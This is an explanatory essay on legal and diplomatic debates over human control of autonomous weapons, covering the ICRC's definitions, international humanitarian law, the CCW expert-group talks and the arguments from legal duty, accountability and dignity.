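# Human control over autonomous weapons: from whether to require it to how to secure it

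## What are autonomous weapons, and what law already binds their use?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Since 2013, states, lawyers and campaigners have argued about how much control people must keep over them. Much of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

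### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. It defines these weapons by what they do. After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of object, such as the infrared signature of one type of tank. A match triggers the strike. The user has chosen a kind of target, a place and a period, but not the individual tank, and probably will not know in advance which one the weapon will hit or when.

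A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine that goes off when enough weight presses on it fits, and the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. That breadth is one reason states found it hard to agree on wording. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing that Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch gave as chair of the CCW's expert group, lists the controversial points: whether existing defensive systems belong in the category, what part a human operator has to play, and whether a weapon must be lethal to qualify. States adopted a characterisation of their own in 2026.

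Ordinary armed drones and decision-support systems are often confused with autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes an armed drone as a remotely piloted aircraft, so a person still finds the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists it separately from autonomous weapons, since the software applies no force itself. The same weapon can be autonomous at some times and not at others, because many weapons have an autonomous mode that the crew can turn on or off.

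Three cases show where the line falls.

A ship's close-in defence gun shoots down missiles seconds before they would hit. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it fires when its radar detects an incoming object that fits its target profile. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, though an operator normally watches and can stop the engagement.

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area, waiting for a target. Some types detect an air-defence radar's emissions and dive on the source. The officer who launches one may know that the enemy has radars in the district but not which ones will be transmitting when the munition arrives. This is also an autonomous weapon, and it is more worrying than the gun because it searches for targets on the other side's territory, where civilians may live.

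A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link is harder to classify. Suppose a pilot selects a tank on the video feed and locks the drone on to it. Jamming then cuts the signal, and the drone's software follows the tank and strikes it. Under the ICRC's definition, this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target and the software only guided the drone there. If the same drone is allowed to look for another vehicle after losing sight of the first, it becomes an autonomous weapon. The two flights might look identical from the outside. In both cases, the pilot can no longer call off the strike if a family walks up to the target, so the definition does not capture everything that matters about control.

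### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers commonly describe a person's role with three labels. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that the human has chosen or approved. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the human watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can step in once the weapon is running. The crew of the ship's gun are on the loop. The officer who launches a radar-seeking munition that cannot be recalled is out of the loop. The drone pilot starts in the loop and drops out when the link fails, even though the pilot chose the target and it has not changed.

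These labels describe a person's position at one moment, but not what that person knows, how much time there is to think, or what the weapon could do if nobody acted. The ICRC points out that some weapons select and engage targets too fast for any real-time intervention. With such a weapon, the gun operator has a stop button but no practical chance to use it. An officer who approves a long list of targets from a decision-support system, at a few seconds each, is in the loop but may add little more than a signature. Someone who releases a munition that nobody can recall is out of the loop, but can predict fairly well what will happen if it operates for ten minutes over empty sea and only a warship's radar matches its target profile.

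In den Bosch illustrated the difficulty for diplomats by asking whether an operator taking the device out of its box before use should count as human intervention. The answer was "Probably not", with the admission that nobody had yet said exactly where to draw the line. A human is present at some stage in the use of every weapon, so a rule that required only human presence would not exclude any weapon.

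### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no rules specific to autonomous weapons, but it covers every means of warfare, and the CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019 that this includes autonomous weapons. Three duties apply to anyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack.

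The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An officer who sets a weapon to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers must therefore make sure that the same model of truck, full of fleeing civilians, will not set it off. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An officer sending a munition after radars must consider who lives beside each radar it might find, and must not launch it if destroying a minor one could bring down a block of flats. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, so an officer may have to choose a weapon that allows a last-minute cancellation if it can achieve the same result as one that doesn't.

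With a rifle or a guided bomb, the attacker makes these judgements about a known target shortly before firing. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make them earlier and more broadly. In the ICRC's reading, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Not all states accept this account of where an attack begins and ends. This matters for proportionality because the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several others weigh military advantage across an attack "as a whole" rather than strike by strike. The ICRC allows this when a group of munitions attacks the radars of one air-defence system in a single raid, but it does not allow unrelated strikes to be weighed together merely because the same machine carried them out.

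The difficulty of the early judgement depends on the target. A warship or a tank is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, and it will almost certainly still be one in an hour. A hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it, and a bridge perhaps only when enemy forces are about to cross. A person's status can change within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, gains protection from attack. The gestures that signal surrender vary so much that the ICRC doubts any target profile could cover them. It concludes that existing law already leaves little room for autonomous attacks on people. But it concedes that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so its conclusion is a strong legal argument rather than settled law.

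Besides imposing duties in attack, the law prohibits some weapons outright, including any that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand or predict what makes an autonomous weapon fire, using it amounts to firing without knowing what it will hit. The problem gets worse if machine learning can change the weapon's behaviour after activation.

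Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected uses and leave the commander to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. A modification that changes how the weapon functions calls for a new review, which is hard to apply to software that keeps learning. The ICRC values these reviews but says they cannot replace international limits. Each state reviews its own weapons according to its own understanding of the law, so one honest reviewer could approve a system that another would reject.

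Legal responsibility for the use of autonomous weapons rests with states and people. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview of the CCW talks, the expert group's 2022 report affirmed that a state bears international responsibility for all its wrongful acts, including those involving these weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. An earlier chair's summary proposed, as a basis for agreement, that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A commander therefore cannot plead that the weapon made the decision. It is less clear whether a court could convict anyone for a strike that nobody intended or foresaw, and that doubt is a large part of the case for requiring control.

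### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the work on new rules has taken place within the CCW, which has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. The convention contains general provisions, while separate protocols ban or restrict particular types of weapons or their effects. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that a war leaves behind. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon in war, and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons often cite it as a model.

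A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols but may decline the rest, according to the treaty text in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent. In July 2023 the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counted 126 parties to the convention, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants.

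The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. It is open to every party, and other states, the ICRC and campaign organisations attend as observers. By 2019 it had produced eleven guiding principles. Its 2023 mandate, reproduced in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". It had ten days of meetings a year and was to report to a review conference in November 2026.

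In multilateral disarmament negotiations, consensus means that no state formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. This is weaker than unanimity, because a government can put its reservations about a text on record and still let it pass. But a single government that formally objects can block the text. The treaty lets a majority of parties, numbering at least eighteen, call a conference on a new protocol, but by CCW practice adopting the protocol takes consensus.

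A state's objection can concern procedure rather than substance. *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (Reaching Critical Will, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless observers faced new restrictions, and the annual meeting of the parties went ahead only informally. A year later, a CCW conference on the mines protocol had no consensus even on its agenda, according to its official record. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia first blocked the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

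The states that blocked agreement in these episodes were not always alone in opposing it. Ebo and Prizeman observe that consensus allows governments to "hide behind" whichever delegation objects aloud, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the November outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. States blocked in Geneva can also pursue a treaty elsewhere. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its final negotiating conference in 2013, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A treaty made that way may not include the states with the most advanced weapons, and in den Bosch has defended the slower consensus route for that reason.

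The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. It could be a sixth protocol, which would bind the states that accept it under international law. It could also be a political declaration, which is a promise, or a technical guide to existing rules and good practice, which is advice. Neither would create new legal obligations. Talks that aim for a binding instrument can end in a political one. Ebo and Prizeman recall that the 2001 UN conference on small arms was at first meant to negotiate a binding instrument but settled by consensus on a political framework.

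The difference between a protocol and guidance is real but smaller than it sounds. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and under guidance every state would still be bound by the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. But a protocol can also shape expectations well beyond its members. By 2005 the ICRC could say that the CCW's amended rules on landmines were widely regarded as minimum norms, which helps explain why a government might fight over the wording of a text it could decline to join.

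## Why require human control over weapons at all?

The phrase "meaningful human control", which is at the centre of the Geneva talks, came from Article 36, a small British campaign organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group called on the British government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 released the paper on 23 April 2013, as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) has the same date.

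### Two phrases with different purposes

Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised Parliament in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The note described this as "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess distinction and proportionality. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this was not enough to count as control.

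Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to identify what the promise lacked, and proposed three minimum requirements for meaningful control. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. One attack may strike several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

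The American phrase is five months older. It comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed on 21 November 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Carter was writing rules for a military that expected to acquire more autonomy and wanted it to work safely, while Article 36 was trying to prevent fully autonomous weapons altogether.

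The Pentagon kept the wording when it revised the directive in 2023. The wording had been central to the American position at the UN, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank. "Appropriate" is intentionally vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment, as American diplomats explained in 2016 (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Just Security, 2026). American diplomats have also resisted the word "control". They objected that it "would obscure rather than clarify" the real problems, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person (Masoud Zamani, *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

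Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, later worked out the content of "meaningful" with the researcher Heather Roff. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not supply that control. They list four elements:

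- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. It should work as expected within known limits, fail without catastrophe, and let an operator find out what it is doing and why.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- Timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention. Someone must start the attack while the information behind it is still current. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and at machine speeds another system might do the intervening.
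- Accountability to a certain standard, for the organisations that produce the weapon as well as for the person who uses it.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements to design and training before a war, to attacks during it, and to inquiry afterwards. They place the decisive judgement about attacks at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign cannot replace a decision about a particular attack. They do not require a person to fire every shot. In *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff insists that the phrase always referred to "processes and rules", because nobody has physical control over an arrow or a missile after releasing it.

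Roff also argued, in a December 2016 paper for the CCW, that the British and American phrases mean essentially the same thing. The American Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons, and the demand for meaningful control rests on the same idea. American doctrine already speaks of positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, and negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. Roff thought these concepts could reconcile the two positions. Scharre (2017), a CNAS analyst, told the UN that the choice of term mattered less than the reasons for involving humans.

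This argument is persuasive about who holds the duties, but less so about how often they must exercise them. Suppose an officer studies the intelligence carefully, then releases munitions that spend a week finding and attacking armoured vehicles across a province. The officer has exercised judgement over the use of force, and an American reviewer could call the level of judgement appropriate. By Article 36's standard, the munitions may have carried out dozens of attacks, few of which the officer controlled. The two standards agree only if the reviewer expects an appropriate level of judgement for each attack, which the directive's wording allows but does not require.

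### The argument from legal duties

The legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to evaluate the particular circumstances of an attack. People cannot do this without knowing enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings at the time of the strike, so they must keep enough control over each attack to know these things and act on them. Most of the dispute over this legal case for human control concerns its first premise, that the law requires people to make the evaluation.

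Article 36 defended the need for human control by pointing to proportionality. Nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive in relation to military advantage. Commanders have to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as other people criticise and respond to those judgements. The British doctrine note had described this as a problem "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 thought that naïve because it implied that a definite solution exists. The group added that the rules have force because people who could break them choose not to, and that nobody would want to deploy a machine with that freedom.

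Distinction can also depend on context. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) treats situational awareness as a condition for lawful autonomy of any kind, human or machine. Ramos (2026), a former American Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar point in *We Shot the Wrong People*. A child crouched by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behaviour and setting. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but not in close combat on the ground.

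Critics reply that these duties exist to protect civilians, and that if a machine killed fewer civilians, it would be perverse to insist on human evaluation and accept the extra deaths. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made this argument in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapons* (2013). They argued that a ban would not work and could block weapons that spare civilians, and that governments should adapt the existing law of war step by step as the technology develops.

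Ramos's own experience gives these critics some support. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction, but concludes that machines should inform such decisions, not make them. One episode can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how often a machine would have erred in the same situation. Ramos also claims that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in close combat, but this is a forecast about technology, and a rule based on it would lose its justification if the forecast proved wrong.

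A better answer to the critics is that a fault in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets, whereas a soldier who misreads a scene makes one mistake (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*). A low average error rate in testing would not rule that out. CNAS (2016) therefore asked for limits on autonomy that keep any failure from becoming catastrophic, but did not require real-time supervision. This risk supports restrictions on where, when and how long a weapon operates, but it does not show that a human must evaluate every target.

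Human control also need not conflict with accuracy. Roff calls it at best wrong-headed, and at worst inhumane, to require an unguided mortar over a more accurate system merely because a person fires the mortar. The four elements do not require that choice. The argument about civilian harm is a strong objection to requiring a person to fire every shot, but a much weaker objection to requiring whoever chooses the weapon to know what it is likely to do.

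Another objection is that IHL nowhere mentions human control. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing rules did not explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons or require meaningful human control over each attack, and it wanted a treaty for that reason. Horowitz and Scharre found that supporters of human control disagreed about its legal status. Some see it as a design principle that helps users comply with existing law. Others see it as a separate legal requirement, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal without human control. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that the requirement was always implicit, and that nobody needed to state it when all use of force involved direct human control.

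Roff and Moyes look for a legal requirement for human control in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which imposes precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that the drafters expected humans to use their judgement in each attack. The text does show that humans bear the duty, but it is less clear that they must judge each target to fulfil it. A commander with good evidence of a weapon's accuracy could claim to have taken precautions by choosing that weapon.

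Their more convincing argument is that the limits of an "attack" are disputed. If armies come to treat a week of scattered strikes as one attack, commanders will formally comply with the law by making a single decision on the first day to cover them all. An explicit requirement of human control would prevent this, so even someone who thinks existing law is sufficient has a reason to want the requirement in writing.

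### Who answers for a strike nobody chose?

Horowitz and Scharre say accountability is the main reason people demand human control. The law of war restrains people partly because they expect to face consequences for breaking it. Courts do not normally punish people for outcomes they neither intended nor could have foreseen. An autonomous weapon might hit a civilian bus even though its developers, testers and commander had all done their work properly, and then nobody would deserve the blame. Supporters of human control conclude that users must keep enough control over each attack that someone can fairly be held responsible for it.

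Early in the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of a machine malfunction for which it is hard to identify a responsible human.

One reply is that military law already deals with this through command responsibility. An officer who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order, whatever weapon is used. Commanders also answer for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Roff and Moyes accept much of this and recommend treating autonomous weapons as tools, so that existing rules apply to the people who use them. But they note that liability for failing to prevent a crime requires both a crime and a commander with "effective control" over whoever committed it. A weapon cannot commit a crime, and an officer who could neither predict nor stop what it did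 had no effective control. The doctrine therefore covers deliberate misuse, and perhaps carelessness, but not a careful officer whose weapon does something nobody expected.

Legislators could close that gap without giving anyone more control, by making the officer who launches a weapon strictly liable for every strike or by punishing poor preparation as dereliction of duty. Roff has compared autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers might be at fault for training them badly. Strict liability would guarantee a defendant, but the defendant might be a lieutenant who could not have prevented what happened. The accountability argument is a good argument for control if we add a premise about fairness: anyone held liable should have had a real chance to act otherwise. The premise is needed because almost any rule for assigning blame would otherwise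 be enough.

Ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone going to prison, and the state remains responsible for its wrongful acts. Anderson and Waxman warned that too much emphasis on individual criminal liability could obstruct machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Unlawful strikes for which no individual is to blame may become more common with autonomous weapons, and how serious that is depends on how predictable the weapons turn out to be.

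### Does it matter what kills a person?

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it were accurate, lawful and traceable to a responsible officer. They argue that everyone, including an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill, is owed recognition as a human being by whoever decides on the killing. A machine matches sensor readings to a pattern and cannot understand what a life is or what it means to end one. If the machine selects the person, nobody has made a decision about that person. On this view, the killing is wrong in itself, even when a human soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

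Human Rights Watch (2016) objected that autonomous weapons would take over life-and-death decisions, "a power previously reserved for humans". Asaro bases the requirement for human control on rights to human dignity that he finds in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that humans should weigh civilian lives against military advantage even if machines could do so lawfully, because the judgement is a moral one.

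The obvious difficulty with appealing to dignity is that death in war is rarely dignified. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and never sees the people it kills. A landmine kills without any understanding of the person who steps on it. Horowitz and Scharre describe pilots who attack beyond visual range using only what sensors and computers show them. Roff adds that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, does not require combatants to be physically close. A family mourning a son might see little difference between his being killed by a shell and by an autonomous drone.

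Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the artillery officer did make a decision about the people at those coordinates, having concluded that they were enemy soldiers. But the user of an autonomous weapon also makes a decision, about everyone who fits a target profile within a certain area. The difference is then one of degree, in how closely a human decision concerned the people who died. The mine is a harder case for both sides. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mostly because they harm civilians long after the fighting has moved on, so the ban does not prove that victims suffer a special indignity. Defenders can still accept the comparison and say that mines wrong their victims too.

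The argument is strongest when limited to weapons that select human targets by a general description. In that form, it does not apply to a ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles. It rests on a moral conviction that evidence about casualties can neither confirm nor refute, and someone who judges weapons only by the harm they do has no reason to accept it. For people who do accept it, it is the only one of the three arguments that would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine.

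### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

Even people who accept the reasons for control may doubt that "meaningful human control" can serve as a rule. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a definition, the phrase would at best shift the debate to what "meaningful" means. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The American wording is also ambiguous, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it that way.

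The lawyer Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had gained wide support without agreement on what it meant. One government could take it to mean human approval of every strike, another a human veto, and another only careful programming. Crootof proposed treating existing IHL as a floor, so that no interpretation could weaken it.

Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" was a deliberate placeholder, meant to show that states still had to agree what kind of control was necessary. Roff has since reported that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for bringing governments to the negotiating table. This is a fair defence of a slogan, but a treaty that left the word undefined would let each government certify its own weapons. Other terms in IHL, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, are also open-ended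 but still binding. However, states can interpret those terms using decades of military manuals and legal argument, which a new phrase would lack.

A strict definition of human control can exclude weapons that armies have long used. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that armies have lacked such awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that a stone cannot be called back after it leaves a sling. They preferred three components drawn from current practice: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, and good design, testing and training give them effective control. By that test, a pilot who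 fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, but a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not.

Governments can also keep a vague phrase and attach specific duties to it. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would do this for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, switch to manual control in an emergency, and keep records of how they selected targets. A court or an inspector could check most of these duties.

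### A ban or a standard of use

Article 36 asked Britain both to keep human control over every attack and to support a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. Zamani finds this confusing because human control serves first as a standard for using weapons and then as a test for outlawing them. A standard of use governs what people do with any weapon, while a ban removes a class of weapons however carefully someone might use them.

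The argument from legal duties mainly supports a standard requiring users to be able to understand and limit a weapon adequately in the setting where they use it. A radar-seeking munition might meet that standard over open sea but fail it over a town. The argument would support a ban only on weapons that no user could adequately understand or limit in any realistic setting, and existing law arguably prohibits those already. The argument from accountability leads to a similar result. It justifies keeping records and naming a responsible commander, but it justifies a ban only where nobody could foresee what the weapon would do, perhaps because its software goes on learning after activation. By contrast, anyone who accepts the argument from dignity should want a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they become, though that argument gives no reason to ban defences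 against missiles.

Campaigners also favour prohibition for practical reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) called for a ban before such weapons came into use, and Article 36 expected the stigma of a treaty to discourage development even in countries that never joined. A rule on how the weapons are used, by contrast, requires governments to trust one another's conduct in battle. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets on their own. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, but an army could drop that step, and its enemies might not find out until the drones were in the air. A ban would be difficult to verify for the same reason, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval.

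## How did the debate move from whether to require control to how to secure it?

In May 2014, at the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, delegates debated whether the decision to use force against people needs human oversight at all. By 2019 most delegates were discussing what type and degree of human control the law required, and in 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument". Most of this shift happened in 2018 and 2019, but it was never complete, because some participants had asked practical questions from the start and some governments never accepted that human control should be a rule.

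### From "if" to "type and degree"

Eighty-seven countries attended the 2014 meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. The first technical question on the agenda was "What are the differences between autonomy and automaticity?" (United Nations, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2014). The ethical discussion produced the sharpest disagreement, according to Boulanin and Grip's *Humanitarian arms control*. Austria, Germany and Sweden considered it unacceptable to give a machine the right to use lethal force. The Czech Republic replied that autonomous weapons might outperform people and so reduce deaths. Austria proposed a freeze on testing and development, which Spain called premature and France opposed because it could hamper civilian research. That November, Russia doubted "the wisdom of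 continuing the discussion work on this topic".

By 2014, some participants were already asking how control would work. At an ICRC meeting in March, some experts thought existing law was enough and others wanted an explicit ban. A third proposal, recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects*, was a legal norm "requiring, and defining" meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36, in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), asked states to explain how they understood control and how they exercised it over existing weapons.

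When the Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017, whether to require human control was still an open question. Reaching Critical Will thought the most crucial issue was how far systems outside meaningful human control could comply with international humanitarian law. In their report, the experts only called for more assessment of human–machine interaction, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*.

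In 2018 delegates discussed both whether to require human control and how to secure it. *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018) described one item on the August agenda as "if and to what degree a human element should and could be secured". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that delegates generally viewed human control as a "core concept" for further work. Someone also asked whether a complete loss of human control might sometimes be "acceptable or even desirable".

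Much of the detailed work that year concerned where people could exercise control. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed delegates a diagram, known as the "sunrise slide", of the stages at which people deal with a weapon, from political direction and research through testing, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. Some delegates argued that no single stage covered the whole human role and that spreading control across all of them would not dilute responsibility. Delegates also suggested that future meetings look at "practice-related considerations", such as which measures of control were feasible.

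The 2018 report included ten "possible guiding principles". One was that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others covered legal reviews, hacking, acquisition by terrorists and the protection of peaceful technology. In 2019 states dropped the word "possible", added an eleventh principle and adopted the list. Under the new principle, human–machine interaction "may take various forms" at different stages of a weapon's life, but should ensure that any use complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on what the weapon can do.

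The agenda item on the "human element" had the same title in both years, but delegates were no longer discussing whether to require human control, as they had been in Surber's description. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), they explored how to define "the type and degree of human responsibility, judgement or control" that any future instrument would need. One option was to require direct human control with specific exceptions, and another was to require meaningful human control and prohibit specific things.

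### From principles to a drafting mandate

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin give the closest contemporary account of this shift in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons "cannot be unlimited", but continuing disagreement about whether this called for new regulation. Their evidence includes the guiding principles and many states' preference for discussing the human role rather than the technical characteristics of weapons.

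Human Rights Watch (2021) reported similar agreement at the September 2020 meeting, where the vast majority of delegations that spoke recognised that humans should have some role. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a treaty and had an interest in finding agreement, but the Latvian chair, Jānis Kārkliņš, reached a compatible conclusion from states' written contributions. According to SIPRI, he identified six areas of agreement, one of which was that states still had to work out the type and extent of human involvement or control needed to comply with the law. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, adds that no country had publicly called for weapons completely outside human control. These accounts are good evidence that open opposition had faded, though "some role" is a very low standard.

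In 2021 the ICRC adopted a formal position on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human command* (2023) quotes a warning that the "loss of human control and judgement" raises humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns. The ICRC turned a general concern about control into proposed rules by recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on the rest.

The argument over principle now centred on whether new rules were necessary. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), a dominant theme of the September 2021 talks was whether existing IHL was adequate. That December, the review conference asked the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) describes an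 emerging consensus at informal talks in June 2022 on many aspects of human control, but a continuing split over whether standards should be binding or voluntary.

Little of that consensus reached the official text. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures, and its conclusions do not contain the phrase "human control".

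The 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it said states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, limit the duration and scope of its operations, and train its operators. It also said states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. A government could accept these measures without accepting the phrase "meaningful human control".

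The group's mandates changed in the same direction. In 2016 the parties asked it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". In 2019 they added the "development" of a normative and operational framework to its tasks, despite Russian objections. The 2023 mandate brought the group closer to drafting.

### Why delegates stopped arguing about autonomy

Delegates turned to human control partly because they could not agree on what autonomy was. At the 2014 meeting, France and the United States thought it premature to define autonomous weapons, while Austria and Germany wanted a fuller definition. Sweden pointed out that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, so any threshold would be hard to set. In 2019, India proposed treating the ability to learn or to redefine a mission as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. That August, Russia insisted that autonomy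 was not a key characteristic of these weapons, because many existing weapons already had it.

Governments could also cite the lack of a definition as a reason to delay action. In 2014, Spain had argued against Austria's moratorium, saying that states first had to define its scope together.

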